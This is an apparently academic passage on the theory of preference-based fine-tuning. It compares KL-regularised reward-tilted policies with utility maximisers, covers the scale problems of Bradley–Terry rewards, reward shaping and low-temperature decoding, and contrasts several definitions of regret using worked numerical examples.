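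Neither interpretation accounts for systematic mistakes by labelers. If most labelers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the utility inferred from their comparisons is higher for the wrong answer, and maximising that utility returns it.

### What comparisons identify

The choice probability depends on the utilities only through s(u(y) − u(y')). Someone with utilities 0, 1 and 2 and a sharpness of 1 chooses exactly like someone with utilities 0, 0.5 and 1 and a sharpness of 2. Even unlimited comparisons can therefore recover only the product su, up to an additive constant for each prompt.

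Gölz and colleagues note that repeated comparisons from a single set of utilities recover them up to an added constant. Their model treats the sharpness as a separate parameter and requires utilities to lie between 0 and 1. This range is a convention that limits the scale, because comparisons alone cannot separate the sharpness from the utilities. Because the constant is unknown, comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot establish whether the best answer to a coding question is worth more than the best poem.

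Perfectly consistent labelers reveal even less. If they always pick C over B and B over A, any scores in that order predict the right choices, and the reward model's loss keeps falling as the gaps widen. In Bradley's version of the product test where two products always beat the other two, the losers' estimated worths go to zero. Gölz and colleagues similarly note that a deterministic vote does not show whether the voter strongly prefers one option or is only breaking a tie. Under the Bradley–Terry model, information about the strength of a preference comes from how often people choose against it.

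### What a change of scale does

Suppose developers write clearer instructions, which make labelers choose twice as sharply without changing their utilities. The product su doubles, and so does the fitted reward. No response has become better or worse, and the maximiser still returns C, but at β = 1 the tilted policy's probability of C rises from 0.211 to 0.517.

The table shows the effect of this and other changes of scale at β = 1.

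| Rewards for A, B, C | Tilted A | Tilted B | Tilted C | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | C |
| 10, 11, 12 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | C |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | C |
| 0, 1.9, 2 | 0.255 | 0.610 | 0.135 | C |

Any change that preserves the order of the rewards leaves the best response the same. The tilted policy stays the same only if every reward for the prompt changes by the same amount. In the last row the order is unchanged, but the tilted policy now gives B most of the probability, because B's reward is almost as high as C's and the reference policy produces B five times as often as C.

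Developers can remove part of this dependence by rescaling the rewards to have variance 1, as Ziegler and colleagues did. In the example, C then has a probability of 0.436 at β = 1 whether the sharpness is 1 or 2, because s cancels. But a single scaling factor for all prompts doesn't remove differences in sharpness between prompts. Labelers might be decisive about code, with s = 2, and hesitant about poems, with s = 0.5. If both prompts have the example's utilities and reference probabilities, the tilted policy without rescaling gives the best response with probability 0.517 for code and 0.109 for poems.

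### Defining the maximiser

For a prompt x, let S(x) be the set of responses that the reference policy gives positive probability, and let u*(x) be the highest latent utility in that set. A policy is a utility maximiser if, for every prompt x, it puts all its probability on responses in S(x) with utility u*(x).

Kang defines the best response over S(x), the same set that the tilted policy is confined to. In practice, this restriction rules out very little. If the reference policy would write a flawless proof once in 10^200 attempts, that proof is still in S(x). "Can produce" therefore means only that the response has a nonzero probability, and a developer who samples from the model may never see the response that the maximiser returns.

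The highest utility must also exist. If responses have a maximum length, S(x) is finite, so some response is best. Without a limit, there could be an endless series of longer answers, each slightly better than the last, and no best one. Kang assumes that the maximum is attained.

When several responses are tied for best, the definition allows any mixture of them. Kang uses a tie-breaking rule to select one maximiser. The rule depends only on which responses are tied, so adding a constant to every reward does not change the selection. The limit of the tilted policy as β goes to zero is one of these maximisers, but utility alone gives no reason to prefer it to the others.

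### Why expected utility never needs randomisation

A policy's expected utility at a given prompt is

U(π) = Σ π(y|x) u(x,y).

A policy's expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible responses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest only if every response the policy might return has that utility. A policy that always returns a single best response therefore does at least as well as any randomised policy.

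Moving 0.01 of probability from response A to response C raises expected utility by 0.02, however much probability C already has. A policy that maximises expected utility therefore gives A no probability.

The KL penalty changes this. Under J, the gain per unit of probability moved from A to C is

u(C) − u(A) − β[log(π(C)/π_ref(C)) − log(π(A)/π_ref(A))].

At the reference policy, both logarithms are zero and the gain is 2. The gain falls as C becomes more probable relative to A, and it reaches zero at the tilted policy. With a single best response, all the randomness remaining in the tilted policy comes from the penalty.

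The argument assumes that a response has the same utility no matter how often the policy gives it, and that the value of a policy is the average utility of its responses. People who want a policy to return a distribution over responses usually reject one of these assumptions, for instance because they value variety across answers.

### Is it the right scale?

Weighting utilities by their probabilities and averaging them needs its own justification. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard one in the 1940s. They considered a person's preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. If those preferences satisfy four axioms, there is a utility scale on which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The scale is unique except for its zero point and unit.

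A randomised policy is a lottery over responses, so its expected utility has to be calculated on this scale. To place B on the scale, one could offer a person a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. If A is at 0 and C is at 2, the utility of B is 2p at the value of p that makes the person indifferent. The Bradley–Terry model instead uses how often people choose each response, and it puts B halfway between A and C because people choose C over B as often as they choose B over A.

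There is a serious case for treating the two scales as one. If people choose more consistently when the difference in utility is larger, choice frequencies show which differences are larger as well as how the responses rank. Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) rests on this idea. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) find a similar aim in the work of the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who drew on both choice under uncertainty and stochastic choice to study utilities with meaningful differences. They describe him as going against the prevailing ordinalist view in economics that choices reveal only an order. One can also combine the two theories directly by assuming that how often people choose one lottery over another depends on the difference in expected utility, so that a single scale accounts for both kinds of choice.

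But consistency also depends on how easy a difference is to see. Suppose 99% of labelers choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one. At s = 1, that is a utility gap of 4.6. If only 60% choose a safe medicine dose over a dangerous one, because few of them know the correct dose, the gap is 0.4. Yet few people would risk a dangerous dose to avoid a spelling mistake. The sharpness differs between these pairs, but a model with a single s represents that difference as a difference in utility.

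The scale also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. Hamilton and colleagues note that models with normal and logistic noise usually give very similar fits. The two models differ more on near-unanimous choices. When people choose the same option from a pair 99.99% of the time, the utility gap is 9.2 times that of a pair where they do so 73% of the time under logistic noise, but only 6.0 times under normal noise. The tilted policy is sensitive to this difference because it exponentiates the gaps.

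Some experimental evidence counts against the combined theory. If two lotteries are each mixed with the same third outcome in the same proportion, the difference in expected utility between the mixtures does not depend on what the third outcome is, so choice frequencies should not depend on it either. Loomes and Sugden tested this prediction in 1998 and firmly rejected it. Expected-utility theory or the assumption about noise could be at fault, and choosing between lotteries is quite different from judging text. Still, the result makes it hard to assume without further evidence that the two scales coincide.

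If they do not, the maximiser can stay the same. Suppose the gamble shows that people are indifferent at p = 0.9, because naming the bug is most of what they wanted. B's utility is then 1.8 instead of 1, and C is still the best response, but other comparisons between policies change. A policy that gives A or C with equal probability ties with always answering B on the scale taken from choice noise, but on the lottery scale it scores 1 and B scores 1.8. If developers use the lottery scale for the reward, the tilted policy changes too, and at β = 1 B's probability rises from 0.389 to 0.586. Developers cannot tell which scale is right from comparisons between single responses, however many they collect.

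## Why do the two targets differ even when the reward is exactly right?

Suppose the problem of scale is solved and the reward equals the latent utility, r = u. In the crash example at β = 1, the reward-tilted policy still gives the working fix only 21% of the time. Its expected utility is 0.811, while the utility maximiser's is 2. The difference of 1.189 is the utility shortfall.

This figure comes entirely from the KL penalty, not from bad data or incomplete training. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) makes a similar point about lost diversity, which it traces to the objective, regardless of the algorithm used to optimise it.

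### A bound on the shortfall

Let y* be the best response. The tilted policy maximises J, so it scores at least as high on J as a policy that always answers y*:

J(π*) ≥ u(y*) − β log(1/π_ref(y*)).

Since the penalty is never negative, the tilted policy's expected utility is at least J(π*), which gives

u(y*) − U(π*) ≤ β log(1/π_ref(y*)).

The left side is the shortfall. The right side is the penalty that a policy would incur for always giving the best response.

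| β | Shortfall | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.58 | 14.98 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

At β = 1 the bound is useless, because no policy in the example can have a shortfall greater than 2, but it becomes informative as β shrinks. The shortfall never grows as β shrinks, because expected utility rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the variance of utility under the tilted policy.

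The bound is sometimes tighter than this. If a response has a reference probability of one in a million, β = 1, and every other response has the same lower utility, the bound is 13.8. The shortfall depends on how much better the rare response is.

| Advantage of the best response | Its tilted probability | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.00015 | 5.00 |
| 11.5 | 0.09 | 10.47 |
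| 13.8 | 0.50 | 6.95 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 0.04 |

When the reference policy rarely produces a better response, the tilted policy gains almost none of the improvement if it is modest, but captures it if it is enormous. The tilted policy loses the most reward relative to the utility maximiser in between, when the improvement is large but not quite large enough to offset the response's rarity.

Applied to exact strings of text, the bound can look much worse than it is. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a log(1/π_ref) of 69. But a good answer usually has many paraphrases that are nearly as good. Let q be the total reference probability of all responses within ε of the best. A policy that keeps only those responses, in their old proportions, has a divergence of log(1/q) and loses at most ε, so the same comparison gives

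shortfall ≤ ε + β log(1/q).

The bound depends on how rarely the reference policy produces a response about as good as the best one. If the 0.05 for response C is the total probability of all wordings of the working fix, the bound is still 3.00 at β = 1, however rare each wording is. Counting B as good enough (ε = 1, q = 0.30) lowers the bound to 2.20.

### How small β has to be

Suppose y* has reference probability p and beats every other response by exactly Δ. Under the tilted policy, the odds of y* against everything else are

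[p/(1 − p)] × exp(Δ/β).

These odds equal 1 when β = Δ/log((1 − p)/p), so for p below one half, y* gets at least half the probability only if β is at or below this value. With Δ = 1, the limits on β are as follows.

| Reference probability of y* | Largest β that gives it 50% | Largest β that gives it 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.340 | 0.133 |
| one in a thousand | 0.145 | 0.087 |
| one in a million | 0.072 | 0.054 |
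| one in a trillion | 0.036 | 0.031 |

The required β depends logarithmically on rarity, so going from one in a million to one in a trillion only halves it. It is proportional to Δ, so reducing the advantage from 1 to 0.1 makes it ten times smaller.

Ziegler and colleagues used penalty weights (β) of 0.1 and 0.03 on rewards with variance 1. With β = 0.1, a response whose reward is one unit higher than any other's gets at least half the probability if its reference probability is at least one in 22,000. With β = 0.03, a reference probability of about three in 10^15 is enough. Those penalties were weak by this measure, although a particular paragraph of text can easily have a reference probability below either threshold.

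Theorists often use stronger penalties relative to the reward. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) takes rewards between 0 and 1 and notes that a small η = 1/β keeps the policy close to the reference, so the regularised objective differs greatly from the unregularised one. With such rewards, tilting can multiply a response's probability by at most exp(1/β). At β = 1 this limit is 2.72, so a response that starts at one in a million cannot reach three in a million, even if it is the only good one.

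A policy that often misses the best response can still lose little utility. If the utilities in the crash example were 0, 1.9 and 2, the tilted policy at β = 0.2 would return C only 25% of the time, but it would return B nearly all the rest of the time, so its expected utility would be only 0.08 below the maximum.

A developer can also reduce the shortfall by changing the reference instead of β. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) measures the penalty from the sampler, the recent copy of the model that generated the training data. In the version that treats a whole response as one choice, the target of each update is the sampler's distribution tilted by exp(r/β). If every update were exact and its result became the next sampler, k updates would give the original reference tilted with a penalty weight of β/k. Starting from β = 1 in the crash example, two updates would raise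 expected utility from the reference policy's 0.35 to 1.38, and five would raise it to 1.97. The penalty on each update covers only the change from the current sampler, so the policy can end up far from the original reference. DeepSeek-R1's training periodically replaces the reference policy, which tends to have the same effect.

### The tilt's most probable response

The tilted policy's most probable response is not always the one that maximises utility. In the crash example at β = 1, it is still A.

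Taking the logarithm of the tilted probability and multiplying by β shows what the most probable response maximises:

u(y) + β log π_ref(y).

This is also the value of J for a policy that always answers y, so the most probable response is the best single answer according to J. At β = 1, J is −0.36 for always answering A, −0.39 for B and −1.00 for C, so A is narrowly the best. B becomes the best when β falls below 0.97, and C when it falls below 0.62.

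Whether returning the most probable response helps depends on whether β is above or below these values. At β = 1 the user always gets the checklist, with utility 0, which is worse than the average random draw from the tilted policy (0.81) or even from the untrained reference policy (0.35). At β = 0.5 the user always gets the working fix, with utility 2, while random draws from the tilted policy average 1.38. The tilted policy's most probable response can therefore be the maximiser's answer even when its samples are mediocre on average, but only if β is small enough.

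Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino analyse a case in which choosing the more probable answer works well. Each question has two possible answers, and the log-odds a system gives to the correct one are assumed to be normally distributed across questions. If the mean and variance are both 1, always choosing the more probable answer is right 84% of the time, while sampling is right about 70% of the time. Choosing the more probable answer works well here because it is the correct answer on most questions. That condition does not hold in the crash example at β = 1.

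### What low-temperature decoding returns

Sampling whole responses at temperature T means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. For the tilted policy, that gives

π_ref(y)^(1/T) × exp(u(y)/(βT)), rescaled to sum to 1.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino study a family of policies in which the two exponents vary separately. If only the exponent on the reference policy grows, the policy approaches the reference policy's most probable response. Lowering the temperature raises both exponents in a fixed proportion, so the policy approaches the reward-tilted policy's most probable response.

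In the example, halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises expected utility from 0.81 to 1.38, whereas halving the temperature at β = 1 lowers it to 0.68.

*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model's probabilities are raised to a power α, expected reward changes with α at a rate equal to the covariance between the reward and the model's log-probability. The paper proves this for tasks where an answer is right or wrong, but the algebra holds for any utility. For the tilted policy, sharpening (increasing α) lowers expected reward at β = 1, where the covariance is −0.16, and raises it at β = 0.5, where the covariance is +0.30.

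They also tested sharpening on a language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 20 randomly chosen problems from a mathematics benchmark and powers of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. One problem reached perfect accuracy at a power of 2, while another did best at 16. Using a power of 2 for every problem lowered accuracy by an average of 0.13 compared with using the best power for each, and a power of 4 lowered it by 0.17. The sample is small, but it shows that the model's most probable answers were better than its typical ones on some problems and not on others.

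In practice, decoding software applies a lower temperature to each token's distribution, which Xiao and colleagues stress is different from sharpening the distribution over whole responses. Suppose A's probability of 0.400 in the example is split evenly among eight wordings of the checklist, all starting with the same word, while B and C each have one wording and a different first word. B is then the most probable whole response, at 0.389. But a zero-temperature decoder, which always takes the most probable next token, starts with the checklist's first word, at 0.400, and produces one of the checklist wordings. It can therefore return a response that is neither the best nor the most probable.

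### Exaggerating the reward

If the penalty keeps a correct reward from maximising the user's utility, one response is to train on a deliberately incorrect reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose one. In its motivating example, the base model answers a political question with a left-leaning answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral answer with probability 0.1. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1 and these true utilities as rewards, the tilted policy gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time, and the user's expected utility is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3 instead, the neutral answer's probability rises to 69% and expected utility to 1.69.

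With only two responses, this is equivalent to dividing β by three. The gain also comes with more divergence from the base model, up from 0.07 to 1.00 nats.

With more responses, the best way to distort the reward is less obvious. Wang, Lin and colleagues treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader is whoever supplies the reward model, and can choose any reward between 0 and a bound R. The follower is the language model, which returns the tilted policy for that reward. Knowing how the follower will respond, the leader chooses the reward to maximise the user's expected utility under the true utilities.

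They prove that the best reward has only two levels, apart from exact ties. Every response whose utility is above a threshold gets R, and every response below it gets 0. The reason is that raising the reward of a response y changes the user's expected utility at the rate

π(y) × (u(y) − U(π))/β.

This is positive if y is better than the policy's current average and negative if it is worse, so the best choice is to push each reward as far up or down as the bound allows. The threshold must therefore equal the expected utility of the policy it produces.

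The threshold is the value of m at which the weighted differences u(y) − m average to zero over the base model's responses. Responses below m have a weight of 1, and those at or above it have a weight of exp(R/β). The average falls as m rises, so bisection can find the threshold. In practice, the average is estimated from a handful of sampled responses.

In the crash example with β = 1 and R = 2, the threshold is 0.887, so the best reward gives 2 to both B and C and 0 to A. The result compares with two alternatives as follows.

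| Reward for A, B, C | Tilted A | Tilted B | Tilted C | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (the true utilities) | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.81 |
| 0, 2, 2 (the threshold rule) | 0.240 | 0.633 | 0.127 | 0.89 |
| 0, 0, 2 (only the best) | 0.531 | 0.189 | 0.280 | 0.75 |

The threshold rule raises expected utility by making the best response less common. Rewarding only C does worse than using the true reward, because C is too rare to make up for no longer rewarding B. Rewarding only C becomes the better choice once R exceeds 2.64. A five-response example in the appendix to Wang, Lin and colleagues' paper shows the same pattern: a smoothed version of the threshold rule gives an expected utility of 1.39, while rewarding only the top response gives 1.06.

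However, the theorem holds β and R fixed, and developers can usually change β. The threshold policy in the table has a divergence of 0.45 nats from the reference. The ordinary tilt with the true utilities and β ≈ 0.77 has the same divergence and an expected utility of 0.98, the highest possible at that divergence. The two-level reward is best under a different limit, where training may change the odds between any two responses by a factor of at most exp(R/β). A developer who cares about KL divergence and trusts the reward would do better to lower β.

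The experiments only approximate the theorem's setting. Wang, Lin and colleagues replaced the abrupt threshold with a smooth logistic curve, because small errors near the threshold would otherwise flip a reward from 0 to R. They estimated the threshold from 10 candidates and capped the weight exp(R/β) at 2 for numerical stability. They steered generation with two existing methods instead of retraining the models. One scores candidate next tokens directly with the reward model, and the other trains a network to predict the reward of the finished response. They tested Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct on prompts from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness and from a collection of Reddit questions. They used a public reward model in place of the user's utility.

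On 1,000 test prompts per setting, shaping gave the highest average reward in all six reported combinations. The gain over using the reward model directly ranged from 0.10 to 0.32. For Qwen3-8B on the Reddit questions with the trained network, for example, the base model scored 2.95, ordinary steering 3.10 and shaped steering 3.37. The results exclude the trained network for Llama because it had failed to improve on the base model even without shaping.

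They also asked GPT-4 to grade pairs of responses to 300 prompts from 1 to 10 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, with the order randomised. On average, shaped steering won or tied 66.8% of comparisons with ordinary steering, ranging from 59.3% to 75.3%. Against two simpler ways of rescaling the reward, the averages were 69.6% and 66.7%. These rates count ties as wins for shaping, so they are hard to interpret without the number of ties. If a third of comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each score 67%.

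The average rewards are firmer evidence. The comparison was also reasonably fair to ordinary steering, since the researchers tuned β for that method first and then used the same value for the others. Lowering β further had led to worse text or lower grades from GPT-4, so the results suggest that shaping can help when that is not an option. But all the main tests selected the top-scoring token at each step instead of sampling, so they don't measure the expected utility of a tilted policy, which the theorem is about.

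### What the reference policy may know

Defenders of the penalty can reply that the shortfall comes with a benefit. A reference policy has learned grammar, facts and what usually follows a question, and a reward model may capture little of this. Wang, Lin and colleagues themselves say that the penalty preserves the base model's competence and fluency. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise lists preserving desirable behaviours during fine-tuning among the penalty's purposes.

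This reply fails if r = u in the full sense, because latent utility already includes fluency and accuracy as far as they matter to the people comparing responses. The reference policy then adds no information about which response is best. The reply holds only if the reward is right about what it covers but leaves something out, as in Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, which relied on the penalty to keep text coherent.

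Even then, the size of β matters. Suppose the reward gives the same score to a clear working fix and a garbled one, and the reference policy writes the clear version 5,000 times as often. The tilted policy keeps that ratio at every positive β. If the garbled version scored 0.1 higher, the ratio would still be about 3,000 to 1 at β = 0.2, where the shortfall in the example is only 0.03. So a reward that merely fails to measure fluency justifies a small penalty, which sacrifices little reward. A large penalty needs a stronger reason, such as a reward that scores bad responses far above good ones, an error covered in a later section.

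A large penalty can also make sense if the omitted qualities are worth giving up some reward for. A tenfold drop in reference probability lowers a response's rank under the tilted policy as much as a loss of 2.3β units of utility would. At β = 1, that is enough to keep A ahead of C. This ranking would be justified if the reward omitted merits of the checklist worth more than 2 units. In the crash example the checklist has no such merits, and the fix is rare only because it is hard to find.

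The case for the penalty therefore depends on why good responses are rare. Some evidence suggests that reference probabilities carry information about quality. *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) compared the preferred and rejected responses in a public dataset, using the average log-probability per token under Llama-3-8B. Pairs with a large gap tended to show clearer preferences. But the method uses the absolute size of the gap, ignoring which response is more probable, so the result does not establish that people prefer the more probable one. Stronger sharpening helped on some of Xiao and colleagues' mathematics problems and hurt on others. In the political example, the neutral answer has a low probability because of the base model's slant, which the user wants training to correct.

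## How is regret defined against each target?

Defining regret requires choosing how to score a policy and which policy to compare it with. Papers on preference-based alignment differ in these choices but often call the result simply "regret", so two guarantees of low regret may bound different quantities. The formulas below are for a single prompt. Theorists usually average over prompts, and an average regret of 0.1 could mean a loss of 0.1 on every prompt, or a loss of 1 on one prompt in ten and none on the rest.

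### Regularised regret

Regularised regret scores policies by J and compares them with the reward-tilted policy:

regularised regret of π = J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*).

The second equality follows from the identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), since β log Z appears in both scores and cancels. Only the tilted policy has zero regularised regret. The shortfall doesn't enter, because this regret is measured against the tilted policy.

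This is the usual measure in the theory of RLHF. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for policies learned from comparisons, and Dandapanthula and colleagues use it to judge a model trained on a cheap substitute for expert opinion.

The divergence averages over the responses of the policy being judged, so the measure is lopsided. At β = 1 in the crash example, a policy that drops C, the working fix, and keeps A and B in their tilted proportions has a regularised regret of 0.237. Suppose there is also a response D, a string of gibberish with utility 0 and a reference probability of one in a trillion. A policy that follows the tilt 99% of the time and returns D otherwise has a regularised regret of 0.226, nearly as much. Yet returning D lowers expected utility by only 0.008 relative to the tilt, whereas dropping C lowers it by 0.318.

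*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves that, for a response of many tokens, the regret equals β times the expected sum, over all steps, of the divergence between the policy's next-step distribution and the optimal one. Suppose the crash answer takes two decisions: whether to give the checklist or name the bug, and then whether to add a fix. The tilted policy names the bug with probability 0.600 and then adds the fix with probability 0.352. A policy that always names the bug and adds the fix has a divergence of log(1/0.600) = 0.511 at the first decision and log(1/0.352) = 1.044 at the second, for a total of 1.555. The expectation is taken over responses written by the policy being judged, so how that policy would continue from an opening it never writes does not affect its regret.

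Wu and colleagues also define regret without a latent utility, which covers preferences that no single utility scale can represent. In their game, two policies answer the same prompt. Each is rewarded when its answer is preferred and penalised as usual for departing from the reference. At equilibrium, both players use the same policy and the value is one half. A policy's regret is one half minus its score against the opponent that does best against it.

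### Ordinary regret and other comparators

Ordinary regret leaves out the penalty and compares with the best response:

ordinary regret of π = u* − U(π),

where u* is the highest utility among the responses that the reference policy can produce. It is zero exactly when π is a utility maximiser.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, allow any policy as the standard. If π_c is the chosen comparator, then

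comparator regret of π = U(π_c) − U(π).

When π_c is the utility maximiser, regret against it is ordinary regret. A weaker comparator is useful when the reference policy almost never produces the best response. Huang and colleagues measure how well the reference policy covers a comparator by averaging π_c(y)/π_ref(y) over the comparator's responses. A higher average means worse coverage. In the crash example, it is 20 for always answering C, 4 for always answering B and 1.73 for the tilted policy at β = 1. Huang and colleagues prove that, with an imperfect reward model, every method's worst-case regret has a lower bound that grows with this average.

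In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study writing assistants whose users correct the drafts, with the expected amount of editing as the cost. Their main analysis uses regularised regret, but in the appendix they define another measure because, they observe, people often want to compete with the regularised policy while caring only about the unregularised cost. In terms of utility, the negative of cost, this measure is U(π*) − U(π), where π* is the regularised policy.

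This mixed measure can be negative, because the tilted policy does not have the highest expected utility. Always answering C, for example, scores −1.189. A policy can also score zero without being the tilted policy. Answering C with probability 0.406 and A otherwise gives the same expected utility as the tilted policy, 0.811, but its regularised regret is 0.50.

The table compares four policies at β = 1.

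| Policy | Regularised regret | Ordinary regret | Regret against always B | Mixed measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.209 | 1.650 | 0.650 | 0.461 |
| Tilted policy | 0 | 1.189 | 0.189 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0 | −0.189 |
| Always C | 1.555 | 0 | −1.000 | −1.189 |

The choice of comparator can vary within a paper. In their abstract, Aminian and colleagues describe regret as how far a policy's expected reward falls below that of the tilted policy. Their formal definition uses the true maximiser as the comparator, and they include regret against the tilted policy as an extension. Best-of-4 with the true utilities has a regret of 1.05 by the formal definition and −0.13 by the abstract's.

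### Temperature-zero regret

The fourth measure judges a fitted reward instead of a policy. Let ŷ be the response in S(x) to which r̂ gives the highest score. Kang defines

temperature-zero regret of r̂ = u* − u(ŷ).

Temperature-zero regret is the ordinary regret of a policy that always returns ŷ. The name fits because tilting the reference by r̂ puts all the probability on ŷ as the temperature β goes to zero. Only the top of the ranking matters, so if r̂ has a tie for first place, the regret depends on the tie-breaking rule. For the two-level reward (0, 2, 2) from the previous section, the regret is 0 if the rule picks C and 1 if it picks B.

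Always returning the tilted policy's most probable response differs from always returning the response with the highest reward. With r̂ = u and β = 1, the most probable response is A, which has a regret of 2, although the reward's temperature-zero regret is 0.

The criterion, which Kang does not claim as new, is close to simple regret in the literature on bandits. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees noisy feedback on its choices. Simple regret scores only the learner's final recommendation, not its earlier choices.

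### Each target under the other's measure

The tilted policy has zero regularised regret and an ordinary regret of 1.189, while the utility maximiser has zero ordinary regret and a regularised regret of 1.555. At β = 0.2, the tilted policy's ordinary regret falls to 0.034 and the maximiser's regularised regret falls to 0.007, so it hardly matters which measure a developer uses. At β = 5, they are 1.58 and 13.36 respectively.

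At any positive β, the tilted policy gives some probability to every response that the reference can produce, as Wu and colleagues note. A policy can therefore have zero regret by both measures only if all those responses are equally good.

The conflict grows as a learner answers more prompts and its regret accumulates. Suppose it faces the crash prompt 1,000 times at β = 1. If it plays the tilted policy from the start, its total regularised regret is 0 and its total ordinary regret is 1,189. If it always answers C, its total regularised regret is 1,555 and its total ordinary regret is 0. Each policy is optimal under one measure, but its regret under the other grows linearly with the number of rounds. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that an algorithm whose regularised regret grows only logarithmically may not achieve the best possible ordinary regret.

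Total regret also depends on which responses count. In the online procedure that Wu and colleagues analyse, each round draws one response from the learned policy and another from the reference policy, and a person compares them. The total includes only the learned policy's regret. Counting the reference policy's regret as well would add 0.209 per round in the crash example, so the total would grow linearly however well the method learned.

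Kang's cumulative measure is further removed from what users receive. In each round, it scores the response with the highest fitted reward, while the method collects feedback on responses sampled from the tilted policy. If the fitted reward is perfect, total regret stays at zero even though people keep seeing checklists.

### What errors in the fitted reward do to each measure

Suppose training returns the exact tilt of a fitted reward at β = 1. In the first row of the table, the fitted reward has no error. In each of the other rows, one response's score is wrong.

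| Fitted reward for A, B, C | Ranked first | Temperature-zero regret | Regularised regret of its tilt | Expected utility of its tilt | Ordinary regret of its tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | C | 0 | 0 | 0.811 | 1.189 |
| 0, 1, 4 | C | 0 | 0.474 | 1.494 | 0.506 |
| 0, 1, 0.9 | B | 1 | 0.062 | 0.616 | 1.384 |
| 1.9, 1, 2 | C | 0 | 0.366 | 0.248 | 1.752 |

The reward (0, 1, 4) scores C two units too high. The ranking is still right, so the temperature-zero regret is 0. But the tilt now raises C's probability from 0.211 to 0.664, and the regularised regret is 0.474. Users are better off, with expected utility up from 0.811 to 1.494, because the error offsets the penalty. The regularised regret still measures a real loss if divergence from the reference matters. The policy is 1.41 nats from the reference, and under J the extra utility is smaller than the added divergence penalty.

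With scores of (0, 1, 0.9), C's score is 1.1 units too low and B ranks first by 0.1. A system that returned the top-ranked response would lose one unit of utility. Yet the regularised regret is only 0.062, lower than the untrained reference policy's 0.209, because C is rare even under the correct tilt and undervaluing it shifts little probability. This example is the strongest case against treating low regularised regret as evidence that the reward model ranks the best response first.

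The last row shows that a reward with no temperature-zero regret can still produce a bad tilted policy. The reward (1.9, 1, 2) overrates the checklist but still puts C narrowly ahead, so it has a perfect score by Kang's measure. Its tilt returns the checklist 82% of the time and has an expected utility of 0.248, below the untrained reference policy's 0.35. This tilt also has lower regularised regret than the tilt of (0, 1, 4), which gives users six times as much utility. Regularised regret measures how far a policy is from the target tilt, but not whether the policy gives users more or less utility than that tilt.

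### Converting one regret into the other

Regularised regret does limit how much utility a policy can lose relative to the tilt. Start by adding and subtracting the tilt's expected utility:

ordinary regret of π = [u* − U(π*)] + [U(π*) − U(π)].

The first bracket is the shortfall. The second is the mixed measure, and bounding it takes two steps.

The total variation distance, TV, between two policies is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other. Moving a unit of probability changes expected utility, U, by at most R, the difference between the highest and lowest utilities. Therefore U(π*) − U(π) ≤ R × TV(π, π*). Misra and colleagues use the same argument in their setting, with a constant twice as large.

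Pinsker's inequality, which also lies behind the limit on reward gains that Aminian and colleagues use, says that TV is at most √(KL/2). Since KL(π‖π*) is the regularised regret divided by β,

ordinary regret ≤ shortfall + R √(regularised regret/(2β)).

For the reward (0, 1, 0.9), with R = 2, the square-root term is 0.352 and the actual loss relative to the tilt is 0.195. The bound on ordinary regret is therefore 1.541, and the true value is 1.384. The same argument also bounds gains over the tilt. For the reward (0, 1, 4), the square-root term is 0.974 and the actual gain is 0.683.

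There is no similar bound in the other direction. Always answering C has no ordinary regret, but its regularised regret is about 3.00β − 1.65 when β is large and grows without limit as β increases. Even closeness to the tilt in total variation does not bound the regularised regret, as the policy with 1% gibberish showed. Misra and colleagues point out that a policy can be close in total variation and still have an infinite divergence from the reference. They assume a limit on the ratio between the policy's probabilities and the reference's to rule this out.

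The square root makes the conversion weak when β is small. If the regularised regret is 0.01 and β is also 0.01, the extra term is 1.41, most of the range of utilities. An exact relation gives a better answer here. Because J(π) is U(π) minus the penalty,

ordinary regret = [u* − J(π*)] + regularised regret − β KL(π‖π_ref).

For the tilt of (0, 1, 4), this is 1.441 + 0.474 − 1.409 = 0.506. Because of the last term, a policy can have higher regularised regret than another but lower ordinary regret. This can happen when the policy gains utility by moving further from the reference.

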